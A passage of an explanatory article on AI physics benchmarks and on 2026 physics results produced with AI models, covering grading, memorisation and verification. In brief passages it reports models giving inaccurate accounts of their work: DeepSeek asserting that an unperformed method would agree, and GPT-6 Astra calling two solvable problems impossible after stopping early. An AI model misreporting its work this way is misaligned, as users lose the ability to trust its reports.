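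One Discover problem starts from a paper on waves in layered materials and uses a 4 × 4 matrix C whose eigenvalues depend on two parameters, u and v. A projector is a matrix that picks out the part of a vector belonging to one eigenvalue or group of eigenvalues. When two eigenvalues merge far from any others, their separate projectors can grow without limit, but the sum of the two, which is the projector for the pair, stays finite. The problem changes the conditions so that two pairs merge at the same point, u = v = 0. The solver must determine whether the projector for each pair still stays finite.

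1. The matrix H = C + C⁻¹ has only two distinct eigenvalues, h₊ = 2 + u + v and h₋ = 2 + u − v, one for each pair.
2. The projector for the first pair is therefore E₊ = (H − h₋I)/(h₊ − h₋) = (H − h₋I)/(2v), where I is the identity matrix.
3. As u and v approach zero, the numerator approaches a matrix that is not zero, while the denominator vanishes. E₊ therefore grows without limit.
4. The other projector, E₋ = (h₊I − H)/(2v), grows too, but the sum E₊ + E₋ = I stays finite.

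A model that applied the familiar rule to each pair would get this wrong. DeepSeek v4 Pro was the only model to solve all five parts of the full problem without tools, but it solved only three with them. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model to solve all five with tools.

Each part earns 1 if the conclusions, the necessary derivations and the conditions under which they hold are all correct, and 0 otherwise. The grader accepts any valid derivation, not just the one in the reference solution. In one Reproduce problem, DeepSeek found the paths of light rays correctly by one method but only asserted that a second, explicitly requested method would agree, so it received no credit for that part.

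The table gives the share of problems in which every part was correct, with the average share of correct parts in brackets:

| Model | Reproduce | Discover, no tools | Discover, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% (88%) | 74% (91%) | 79% (95%) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% (87%) | 56% (83%) | 77% (92%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% (82%) | 33% (59%) | 30% (69%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% (84%) | 19% (58%) | 40% (72%) |
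| Kimi K2.6 | 49% (80%) | 23% (63%) | 37% (74%) |

Without tools, four of the five models did worse on Discover than on Reproduce, as one would expect if they relied on familiar arguments. Memory could have helped on Reproduce, since seven of its 16 source papers are well-known works on string theory and related subjects from 1997 to 2002. Most Discover problems are based on papers from July and August 2026.

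But the two sets contain different problems, and Discover problems have more parts on average (5.2 compared with 4.4), so the gap doesn't measure the effect of changing a condition. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Discover. A cleaner test would give models both each Discover problem and a version with the original condition.

On the Discover problems that models answered both with and without tools, calculation errors fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. The runs with tools also allowed longer responses and several rounds of work, so the tools may not explain the whole improvement. Still, it makes sense that models can use code to catch a wrong coefficient more easily than a wrong assumption.

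DeepSeek made a conceptual error when it concluded that three polynomials had a root in common because each pair of them shared one. For example, if the roots are {1, 1/2, 1/3}, {1, 1/4} and {1/2, 1/4}, every pair shares a root but no root belongs to all three. A program could have confirmed each shared root without detecting the error.

### When only the numbers change

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller change in *ABench-Physics*. They altered only the numbers in 100 physics problems, with three variations of each. An answer had to be within 1% of the reference to count as correct.

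Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode scored 75% on the original problems and 53% on the variations. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51%, and the average drop across 15 models was 22.5 percentage points. The team concludes that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

The drop is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the two scores follow different rules. A model received credit for an original problem by solving it once, but it received credit for the variations only if it solved all of them. Suppose a model always solves 40 of the 100 problems and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 60, whatever the numbers are:

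- On one version of each problem, it scores 40 + 60 × 0.6 = 76%.
- If it must solve three versions of each, it scores 40 + 60 × 0.6³ ≈ 53%.

This imaginary model has almost exactly the same drop as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although changing the numbers does not affect it. The real models may have been sensitive to the numbers, but only their average score on single variations could show this.

The paper also reports that performance dropped less for models trained with reinforcement learning than for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Its own results don't support this well, since o3, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, had the largest drop.

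The closest newer comparison is in school mathematics. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems in pairs, an original and a version with changes such as different names or numbers. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the changed versions. The test is much easier than ABench-Physics, so it does not show that newer models would be as steady on physics problems.

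A small effect can also leave the answers unchanged. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) asked a Qwen model for the force that keeps a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s around a circle of radius 1 m. The correct answer is mv²/r = 18 newtons. The question also gave the temperature of the track wall, which is irrelevant, as 9, 18, 27 or 45 °C. The model's probability for the correct answer varied about tenfold and was lowest when the temperature was also 18. The model answered 6 newtons every time, so a test of accuracy would have found no effect.

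### Fragile model or faulty question?

Changing a problem can also break it. Suppose a block rests on a slope with angle θ, where the coefficient of friction is μ = 0.5 for a block at rest or in motion. If the block slides, its acceleration is

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

At 30 degrees this gives about 0.66 m/s². At 20 degrees friction holds the block still, so the acceleration is zero, but the formula gives −1.25 m/s², as if the block would start to slide uphill. A benchmark that put the new angle into the old formula would mark the correct answer wrong and count it as a loss of robustness.

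*EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, uses a program that draws new values until the situation is physically possible and can switch to a different equation when the values require one. The team also paraphrased 275 of the questions to test the effect of wording. For nine of eleven models, the score changed by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With such a check, a larger drop after a change in the physics is more likely to be due to the physics than the wording.

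The Yale audit counted a missing assumption as a benchmark error if solvers needed it and could not clearly infer it from the question. The same rule is useful for altered problems, because a convention that was obvious in the original may not be obvious after the change. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of school mathematics, discarded every altered question that had become ambiguous, then counted the cases in which a model solved the original but not the altered version. A fair estimate would subtract from this count the cases in which the model solved only the altered version, since some answers change in both directions by chance.

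*PHYRD* uses a blind solver, which sees only the question. If its answer disagrees with the reference solution, reviewers check whether the error is in the solver's answer, the question's wording or the reference solution, and any change to the question requires a new blind attempt. Despite these checks, one Discover problem was ambiguous. It asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N. The graders accepted either reading if the model stated its choice and used it consistently.

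That remedy would not suit the question about anomalies, which tests whether a model notices that one word has two meanings. For that question, experts have to decide in advance which ambiguity a good physicist should resolve without help, and make everything else explicit.

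## TheoPhysEval: fifty unpublished problems, forty-nine solved

Each Discover problem in *PHYRD* changes one condition of a published result. Physicists made many of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval in a similar way, by altering their own calculations. Chandra and colleagues released the collection in October 2026 to test how well AI agents solve research-level problems without human help. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.

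### Three conditions for a problem

The team asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply that met three conditions:

1. The problem relates to current research in physics.
2. The contributor knows the answer, which is easy to check but hard to guess.
3. Nobody can look the answer up, in the literature or anywhere else.

An important open problem fails the second of these conditions, because nobody knows its answer. A result that a physicist is about to publish would soon fail the third, and the team advised contributors to publish such results instead of donating them. That leaves work that is new but minor. Some contributors found a suitable calculation in their research notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often they took one from a recent paper and changed some parameters.

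The contributor could reuse the original code or notes, but anyone else has to find the paper, understand it, reconstruct the calculation and then adapt it. Supervisors often set new graduate students exercises like this. Without AI, a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI agents could already solve because they wanted a score that reflects the difficult calculations physicists encounter. Other benchmarks drop such problems, which makes their scores hard to interpret. FirstPrinciples, a non-profit physics organisation, notes that PhysUniBench, a test of university physics, excludes easier questions that current models can solve, so its overall scores of about 17% to 37% may look disproportionately low. In the extreme case, if a benchmark dropped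 the 70 questions out of 100 that a model could solve, the model would score zero on the remaining 30.

The organisers only partly achieved this, because they invited people they knew and because hard calculations with definite answers are easier to find in some fields than in others. Quantum field theory, scattering amplitudes, holography and gravitation together account for 23 of the 50 problems, while biological physics and the theory of random processes together account for five.

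### From a black hole to a number

One problem, two sentences long, is to find the "Page time" of a particular black hole. Black holes slowly give off radiation. The entropy of this radiation, which measures how strongly it is entangled with what remains inside, rises at first. If the black hole does not destroy information, the entropy must stop rising at some point, called the Page time.

Physicists can calculate the entropy with holography, which turns the question into one about geometry. The entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest surface with a given edge, in a curved spacetime that has one extra dimension. In this problem, the spacetime has four dimensions and contains a black string, which is a black hole stretched along a line. Two tilted sheets called branes bound the spacetime and meet at a defect.

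The entropy is set by whichever of two surfaces starting at the defect has the smaller area. One ends on a brane, and its area stays constant. The other passes through the horizon to the defect on the far side, and its area grows with time because the interior of the black hole stretches. The entropy therefore rises until the growing area equals the constant one, which happens at the Page time. With made-up numbers, if the constant area is 16 and the other starts at 10 and grows by 2 per unit of time, the Page time is 3.

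The real areas take more work:

1. Find the earlier paper, which solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite its equations for four dimensions.
3. Solve them on a computer. Some terms become infinite at the ends of the surface, so the solver needs an approximate formula there. In between, it guesses a starting value, follows the equation to the other end, sees how far it has missed and corrects the guess.
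4. Find the time at which the two areas are equal.

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru who helped coordinate the project, took about a day to solve the problem, even though he is an author of the earlier paper. The team estimates that before modern agents, few other experts could have solved it, and that those who could would have needed several days.

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem both with and without web search. The other three agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed both times. With web search, Gemini and GLM used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, so they skipped step 2. Without it, all three calculated the lengths of shortest lines, which would have been correct in three dimensions, instead of the areas of smallest surfaces. DeepSeek failed with web search despite writing 3.9 million tokens, while Astra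 wrote about 13,000.

### Turning a formula into numbers

The Page time is a number, but the question about axions turning into photons originally asked for a formula. That formula contained the dielectric function, which describes how a material responds to electric fields.

To get numerical answers instead, Chandra and colleagues specified a simplified material whose electrons absorb energy only in packets of 16.6 electronvolts (eV). They also supplied the strength of the axion's coupling to light, the refractive index and the axion's speed (a thousandth of the speed of light). The agents had to calculate the conversion rate for axion masses of 25 and 15 eV.

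An axion this slow has almost no energy beyond its mass. At 25 eV, it can give one packet to the electrons and leave 8.4 eV for the photon. At 15 eV, it can't supply even one packet, so the second rate should be zero. The first rate is a very small decimal number that depends on every factor in the formula, so a solver can't guess it and will get it wrong by losing a factor of 2 or π. The team also sometimes gave values for irrelevant quantities, which a solver has to recognise and ignore.

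One disadvantage of this method is that a numerical answer doesn't show which convention was used. Physicists usually write the axion's interaction with a factor of 1/4, which the printed problem leaves out. Without that factor, the same coupling strength would give a rate 16 times as large. The omission did little harm, since nine of the ten attempts (five agents, each with and without web search) matched the reference solution.

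The team discovered only after the final runs that two other problems were more ambiguous. One asked for a series for π but did not specify the number of subtractions in the method. Agents had used either one or two, so the grading key accepts answers for both. That seems fair to the agents, but it means the team settled part of the key after seeing the answers.

Some of the numbers are also easier to guess than others. The answer to one problem is a single whole number, the count of independent terms an expression can have, but neither DeepSeek nor GLM found it in two attempts.

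### Results with and without web search

Every agent attempted the 50 problems twice, once with web search (the "realistic track") and once without it (the "isolated track"). Agents could write and run code in both tracks. Most problems had an eight-hour limit, and no agent received hints.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Problems with a different result | Cost per problem with web search |
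|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 3 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 4 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 7 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 10 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 17 | $6.23 |

The figure for GLM uses list prices; the team paid a flat $180 for both tracks together. DeepSeek was also the cheapest per solved problem, at about $1.39 compared with $2.37 for Astra, but it solved only about half the problems, so someone who needs a particular answer may not get it.

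The fourth column comes from the grades for individual problems. For the weaker agents, the total changed little because many gains and losses cancelled out. Across all five agents, 22 results were better with web search and 19 were better without it. Since each agent ran only once per track, nobody can tell how many of these differences were due to search rather than chance.

In some cases the cause is clear. In one problem, the task was to find where heavy particles collect around a pair of vortices. Opus found the relevant paper on the web but used the paper's starting conditions instead of those in the question. Without web search it answered correctly. GLM did better without web search mainly because of four linked problems on the structure of atoms and solids. In its attempt with web search, it made an early sign error that spoiled all four.

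Astra missed three more problems without web search and wrongly called two of them impossible. It also stopped early, using less than a fifth of the tokens it used on the same problems with web search. Astra may therefore have failed more because it stopped too soon than because it lacked information.

### Remembering the literature, not the answers

Many of the problems require detailed formulas from research papers, and agents on the isolated track usually had no access to those papers. Chandra and colleagues infer from the similar totals that models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

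The best evidence that models relied on recall comes from a problem about a spacetime that looks like a black hole from a distance but has no horizon. The task is to find the two lowest frequencies at which a field can vibrate there. The problem refers to a 2016 paper and sets k = 1, m = 0 and n = 3 without defining these labels, and no physicist could derive the definitions from the problem alone. Astra and Opus solved it without web search, so they almost certainly remembered the definitions from the paper.

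As far as the team knows, nobody had published the two frequencies, so the models could not have remembered them. They had to recall the setting and then do a new calculation in it. In QFT-Bench, by contrast, a model could have repeated the determinant from lecture notes. Knowing the literature is a fair advantage that human experts can also have.

On other problems, the models may have reconstructed a method instead of recalling it. One problem builds a model of electrons in a chain, using a construction from a paper posted in May 2026, a few months before the tests. Astra, Opus and Gemini solved it without web search. If their training data ended before May, they must have worked out the method or learned it from earlier papers. Comparing each model's results on problems based on papers from before and after its training cutoff would show how much its success depends on memory.

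### When the answer key was wrong

Kagan-Kans reports that Astra initially solved nearly 90% of the problems, as graded by the original answer key. The team then gave it the human solutions to the others and asked where it had gone wrong. Its responses attributed the mistakes to the human solutions. The contributors checked their work, found subtle errors and corrected them. In each of these cases, Astra's original answer was right.

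"Nearly 90%" of 50 problems is about 44, so the experts had apparently made errors in about five. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who gets free access to ChatGPT from OpenAI, told Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong solutions was his. Karch now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it comments on nearly all of them.

It is unlikely that a model persuaded the experts to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Opus, which comes from a different company, matched the final key on at least one track for every problem except the series for π and the problem that no agent solved. A second model therefore supports all but at most one of the corrections. Two models can share a misconception, but they would rarely reach the same wrong decimals by accident.

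The corrections still favoured Astra because, as in the Yale audit, only rejected answers were reviewed this way. This bias matters less here because a wrong answer would have to match a wrong reference solution to be wrongly accepted, which is improbable when both are long numbers from independent calculations.

However, some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so not all of the calculations were fully independent. The team does not state how many contributors did this. As in the Yale audit, if the tool and the agent made the same mistake, the wrong answer would count as correct. Reviewing a random sample of the accepted answers without AI would be a good check for this. Using AI could also have exposed some problems or solutions to the companies that train the models, and the team says it can't rule this out.

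### The curve that no agent could explain

The one problem that Astra failed with web search shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The equation must be an "autonomous differential equation", meaning a rule for how a quantity f changes that does not mention the time t explicitly. It may contain no derivative of order higher than 1 and at most five terms, with round numbers between −1000 and 1000 as coefficients. The author's answer is

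f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550.

This equation is unusual because it contains both fractional derivatives and a delay. The fractional derivatives, D^(1/5) and D^(1/3), extend differentiation from whole-number orders, such as first and second derivatives, to orders 1/5 and 1/3. They depend on all the values of f from time 0 to t. The delay term, f(t − 1), makes the change at time t depend on the value of f one unit of time earlier.

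The answer must also specify f before t = 0. The author set f = −1.1 there, so the last two terms add up to 500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0 during the first unit of time and have no effect until t = 1, after which they suddenly do. In an ordinary equation of the form f′ = F(f), the slope depends only on the current value of f, so a solver who considers only equations of that form won't find the answer.

Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem unfair, since its solution plays on the term "differential equation". They kept it because physicists' data are often imprecise, and physicists must relax their first assumptions to explain the data. They would also have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well by eye.

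The question seems unfair as a set problem. Agents had to answer 0 if no such equation existed, and a solver who takes "differential equation" in its usual sense could reasonably conclude that none does. The question doesn't mention a delay or the value of f before t = 0. The phrase about the order of derivatives allows fractional ones, but only a solver who already suspects them would read it that way. The problem's author knew what to look for, having started from the equation and drawn the curve from it.

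The problem is more informative as a test of persistence. With web search, Astra wrote only about 3,000 tokens on it, compared with an average of about 18,000. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it never searched thoroughly for the coefficients. So it could come up with the right kind of equation, and computers are good at the kind of search that remained.

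### How certain is 49 out of 50?

A single run of 50 problems leaves some room for luck. An agent that solves 90% of such problems in the long run would solve at least 49 out of 50 about one time in thirty. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's true success rate is roughly 90% to nearly 100%.

Even this range depends on the problems being independent, but several are closely related. The four on atoms and solids build on one another, three are about whether two quantum field theories are equivalent, and three concern the same type of magnetic lattice. An agent that understands one problem in a group will probably solve the others, so the set provides less information than 50 unrelated problems would.

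If web search makes as little difference as the team believes, the two tracks are nearly two runs of the same test. Taking them together, Astra succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts and Opus in 92. Those figures are probably a better guide to the agents' reliability than 98%, and the gap between them is small. With web search, the agents' results differed on only three problems, all of which Astra solved and Opus did not. If two equally good agents differed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time.

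None of this changes the main result. Even with a score of 90%, Astra would be solving problems in more specialties than any one physicist could cover, usually for a few dollars each. The team considers its problems more advanced on average than those in CritPt, on which the same model scored about 32%, so the CritPt score is hard to explain unless that test or its grading is faulty.

### Why there will be no second version

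Models improved quickly. According to Kagan-Kans, a frontier model failed to solve an unpublished problem that Raju gave it in about May 2026. In September, Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems collected by then. Soon afterwards, Astra scored close to 90% on the full set, before the team corrected the answer key.

Raju told Kagan-Kans there would be no second version of the benchmark: "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do." The contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. Open research questions remain, but Raju does not consider posing them an evaluation.

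If one reference solution in ten is wrong, a flawless agent scores only 90%, so Astra's first score was about as high as the original answer key allowed. With longer and harder calculations, the experts would have more chances to make mistakes and might need an AI model to find them, which would make the benchmark depend on the kind of system it was supposed to test.

Raju's ceiling applies to problems that a person must solve before anyone can grade the answer. The problem about the curve is different, because anyone can check a proposed equation by plotting its solution. The team could have lowered the scores by adding more problems like it, but chose not to because the set would no longer have represented ordinary research calculations. Without a successor, TheoPhysEval can still measure progress in weaker agents, since DeepSeek and GLM, the two with openly available models, each solved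 only about half of the problems.

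## From set problems to research: which physics results could be checked

An open research question has no answer key, so if an AI model answers one, physicists need another way to find out whether the answer is right. In 2026, models produced several new results in theoretical physics. Physicists could rely on a computer-verified proof for some of these results but had no check for others.

### A formula that anyone can test on small cases

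*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) presents a formula that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured. Two of the paper's five authors are affiliated with OpenAI.

The formula gives a scattering amplitude, from which physicists calculate how likely particles are to collide and emerge in a particular way. To find an amplitude, they add up Feynman diagrams, one for each way the particles can interact. The calculation becomes nearly intractable at six or seven particles, but the sum often reduces to a simple expression, as The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* (2026) explains. Parke and Taylor found such a formula for gluons in 1986. The expression with four brackets in Woodward and colleagues' training problem is an example of it.

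A gluon can have plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along its motion or against it. Parke and Taylor's formula covers two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. With only one minus gluon and more than two plus gluons, physicists usually took the amplitude to be zero at "tree level", which means counting only diagrams without closed loops. They argued as follows:

1. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector. To produce a number, a diagram must multiply each vector by another one or by a momentum.
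2. The vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of reference. One choice makes the product of any two vectors zero, so each vector needs a momentum.
3. A tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta, which is too few for n vectors, so every diagram gives zero.

Step 2 fails if the gluons line up in a "half-collinear" way, because the same choice then makes the vectors infinite. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no experiment can test the result directly. Guevara and colleagues cared about it because of a puzzle in a simplified version of the gluon theory. Tree diagrams in that version should reproduce the classical theory, which has a rich set of solutions, but the known tree amplitudes seemed too simple to do so. The new amplitudes may resolve the puzzle.

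The team derived a recursion, a rule that determines the amplitude for any number of gluons. The results soon became unwieldy, with 2 terms for four gluons, 8 for five and 32 for six. In the special case where one minus gluon decays into n − 1 plus gluons, these expressions shrank to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the general pattern:

A = F₂ × F₃ × … × Fₙ₋₁.

The factors are easiest to explain when all the outgoing gluons have the same frequency. Each then has a number z that describes its direction, and Fₘ depends on two comparisons:

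- Is zₘ larger than zₘ₊₁?
- Is the average of z₂ to zₘ larger than the average for all the outgoing gluons?

Fₘ is the average of the two comparisons, counting each yes as +1 and each no as −1. It is +1 if both are yes, −1 if both are no, and 0 if they disagree.

Suppose a gluon decays into three others, whose values of z are 0, 5 and 1, with an average of 2. Physicists split the full amplitude into parts, one for each order of the gluons. The formula gives:

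| Order of the values | F₂ | F₃ | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5, 1, 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The team's recursion gives the same three values through a different-looking expression. The theory also requires the amplitudes for these three orders to add to zero, which they do. Weinberg's soft theorem requires that, as one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude become the one for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. For the last gluon, that factor is the last term in the product.

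### From a pattern to a proof

Passing these tests in small cases does not establish the formula for every n. An internal OpenAI model supplied a proof that does.

The recursion sums contributions from every way of dividing the list of outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. For a decay into five gluons, there are 16 ways. The proof shows that any group of two or more gluons contributes nothing, which leaves only the division into single gluons, whose contribution equals the product formula.

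The main step is to show why the larger groups drop out. Such a group could contribute only if, at every cut inside it, the step from one z to the next had the opposite sign to the change in average from the left side to the right. For equal frequencies, an identity rules this out:

Σ (z − z̄)² = Σ [LR/(L + R)] × (right average − left average) × (step across the cut).

The first sum is over the gluons in the group, whose average is z̄, and the second is over the cuts. L and R are the numbers of gluons on each side of a cut. Unless all the values are equal, the sum of squares on the left is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. At that cut, the step and the change in average have the same sign. For the values 0, 5 and 1, the left-hand side is 14, and the two cuts contribute 10 and 4.

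Guevara and colleagues checked the formula by hand against the recursion. The formula was hard to find but easy to test, like the answers to tasks that suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), except that nobody knew it in advance.

The paper credits the models with the general formula and its proof, but not with the half-collinear alignment, the recursion or the idea of looking for a gap in the standard argument. It also does not make clear who simplified the cases up to six gluons, which matters because the pattern is fairly easy to see once those cases are in product form.

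*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) rederived that the amplitudes are zero in ordinary cases and noted the half-collinear exception. What these amplitudes mean for the wider theory is still open.

### Nine loops by two routes

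A second result began at a June 2026 conference in honour of the physicist Lance Dixon, where Anastasia Volovich proposed a nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for any "AI takeover". Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work in the same field, included it in a public challenge to AI companies in August. About a month later, Anthropic's Claude had completed the calculation.

*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, explains the choice of a problem that seemed to need an enormous amount of computation. Nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it, but the difficulty of a computation seemed easier to judge.

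Physicists approximate an amplitude by adding corrections, each with one more closed loop in its diagrams than the last. The work grows exponentially with the number of loops, so most calculations stop at two or three. This calculation concerns six particles in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. Physicists use it to test new methods. Dixon's team had extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

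Claude used the team's "bootstrap" method, which avoids adding up diagrams. The method starts with a general form for the answer (in a made-up example, a + bx + cx²) and uses known conditions to rule out possibilities.

1. It must stay the same when x and 1 − x trade places, so b = −c.
2. It must be zero at x = 0, so a = 0.
3. An easier calculation shows that its slope at x = 0 is 3, so b = 3.

The answer must be 3x − 3x², and any further condition can be used to check it. For instance, the answer passes if another method gives 3/4 at x = 1/2.

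In the real problem, many of the conditions come from patterns in results with fewer loops, and a few come from how the amplitude must behave in special physical limits.

The nine-loop result is too long for anyone to check by reading, since one part of its expansion alone has 30 billion terms, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026). Claude did the calculation by two independent routes. More than 100,000 nonzero coefficients agreed, according to 张's *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Dixon then verified the result independently, and the files are public.

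An algebra mistake in one route would almost certainly have caused a mismatch. But the same model followed both routes, so both could rest on the same misreading of the problem, and Dixon's check protects better against that.

Anthropic's physicists gave Claude a one-sentence description of the problem, then asked only for progress reports every few hours while it worked for several days. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

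In *It Got to My Field* (2026), on the blog 4 gravitons, von Hippel judges the result much easier than a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward. Several papers had already set out a clear recipe for the calculation. Von Hippel had expected that doing it with modest resources would require a new technique, but it did not. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

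Anthropic paid von Hippel for the post, and von Hippel did not see the model's logs. But the company used a publicly available model, Claude Fable 5.1, so other physicists can try similar problems and would soon notice an exaggeration.

The nine-loop problem was also unusually easy to verify. For the other problems in the challenge, von Hippel asked Anthropic to contact the scientists involved before starting, partly to make sure someone had a plan for checking the answer.

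### A proof that still needed physicists

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, with a version in Lean. Yang and Mills introduced this type of theory in 1954, and physicists use it to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Their approximations and simulations work very well, but nobody had shown that the full quantum theory makes mathematical sense. Showing this is the first half of a Millennium Prize problem, so mathematicians had stated the question long before any AI worked on it.

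Lean could not check whether the proof's definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind. In 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*, written before OpenAI released the proof, von Hippel calls this the important question and says that answering it takes expertise in physics. Von Hippel had expected the Yang-Mills problem to be hard for AI to solve because specialists might never agree on what counts as a solution.

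OpenAI approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, and Gross assembled a team of five to examine the proof. The team accepted it in November. In their statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the proof had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. The second half of the prize problem, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass, was still open in late November.

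According to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the 1,147-page proof strengthened a conclusion that physicists already took for granted. The article puts AI's achievements in physics 6 to 12 months behind those in mathematics.

A December article on the same site, 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), reports a further result, by Claude, on an open problem about black holes. It says confidence in the black-hole and Yang–Mills results comes from checks by Lean or independent recalculation, and it finds no major physics discovery led by AI so far.

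### When the only check is an expert

Proposals in quantum gravity, the attempt to combine quantum theory with gravity, are by contrast very hard to check. In November, 虎嗅网 reported that researchers had used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new one. No experiment can test it, because observing quantum effects of gravity would require machines far beyond current technology, and no program can verify it either. Even when a model produces a theory free of contradictions, physicists may still have no way to tell whether it describes the world.

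Most theoretical work is easier to assess than that, but often only a few specialists can do it. After the nine-loop post, readers sent von Hippel their own AI-assisted breakthroughs. Von Hippel replied that only a small number of people can properly judge a given idea, usually those who write papers on the same subject. Someone who doesn't know who those people are has probably not read the literature, and may have accepted a wrong result from the model because they didn't know enough to question it.

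The specialists also have more to read. In the first ten months of 2026, submissions in high-energy theory to the preprint server arXiv rose by about 30% from a year earlier, while Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that annual growth over the previous 20 years never exceeded 8%. The number of submissions does not show how many contain mistakes, but if models speed up writing papers more than checking them, more mistakes will probably get through.

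This problem is smaller when experts use AI in their own field, because they can judge the output. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and that Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, uses OpenAI's models for literature searches and for calculations that were once too long. A Turkish physicist had Claude Opus 5.5 recreate the core of a PhD thesis that had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Claude took 10 hours, and the thesis served as the reference solution.

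Having a model repeat a known calculation is a good way to learn how far to trust it, though it may have seen the published result. In new work, an expert has to decide which steps to recheck. Checking that two steps agree will not reveal a wrong assumption they share.

### The work before a calculation

The gluon and nine-loop results fit the sequence that Chandra and colleagues describe, in which a calculation comes only after a theory, a question and a way to make that question calculable:

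| Stage | Gluon formula | Nine-loop amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Build a theory | Yang and Mills, 1954 | Earlier physicists |
| Choose a question | Guevara and colleagues asked whether the amplitudes really vanish | Volovich and von Hippel chose the challenge |
| Make it calculable | Half-collinear alignment and a recursion | The bootstrap method of Dixon and colleagues |
| Calculate | GPT-5.2 Pro found the formula and another model proved it | Claude |
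| Check | By hand, with the recursion and known identities | Two routes, then Dixon |

In practice, the stages affect one another. Chandra and colleagues write that when a question turns out to be too hard, a good researcher finds a related one that is simpler but equally interesting, and that current agents are not good at changing direction in this way. The set problems in a benchmark never require this, because the people who wrote them know that each one can be solved.

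They also find that agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked to suggest new problems, an agent focuses too much on details that a human might find uninteresting. For these reasons, they conclude that an agent cannot yet take on a major physics problem alone.

These observations come from the team's own experience and conversations. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify the observations, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that they make no claims about future AI. The observations are weaker evidence than their result of 49 problems solved out of 50, which anyone can regrade.

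Sous reports similar difficulties from working with agents on research projects. The agents drift from the task, make inconsistent choices, forget what they have already established and often struggle to find the next useful step, even though they know the techniques. Some of this may come from poor memory over a long project rather than poor judgement in physics. If so, better harnesses could fix that part without any improvement in the model's judgement.

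The Yale audit does not take AI's successes on open mathematics problems as proof of equal ability in physics, because physicists also have to build models, decide which details to leave out and choose suitable assumptions.

### Will better calculators become researchers?

Some physicists expect stronger models to acquire the missing abilities. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University, who uses AI agents heavily, made this case in a talk covered by Physics World. He argued that the number of parameters in models grows about tenfold a year, while people are "not growing much smarter". In his view, humans may never understand a theory of everything, just as cats will never understand chess.

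Parameter count is a poor measure of ability in physics. In Woodward and colleagues' experiment, a newer model with 4 billion parameters beat an older one with 7 billion, even after the team trained the older one on quantum field theory.

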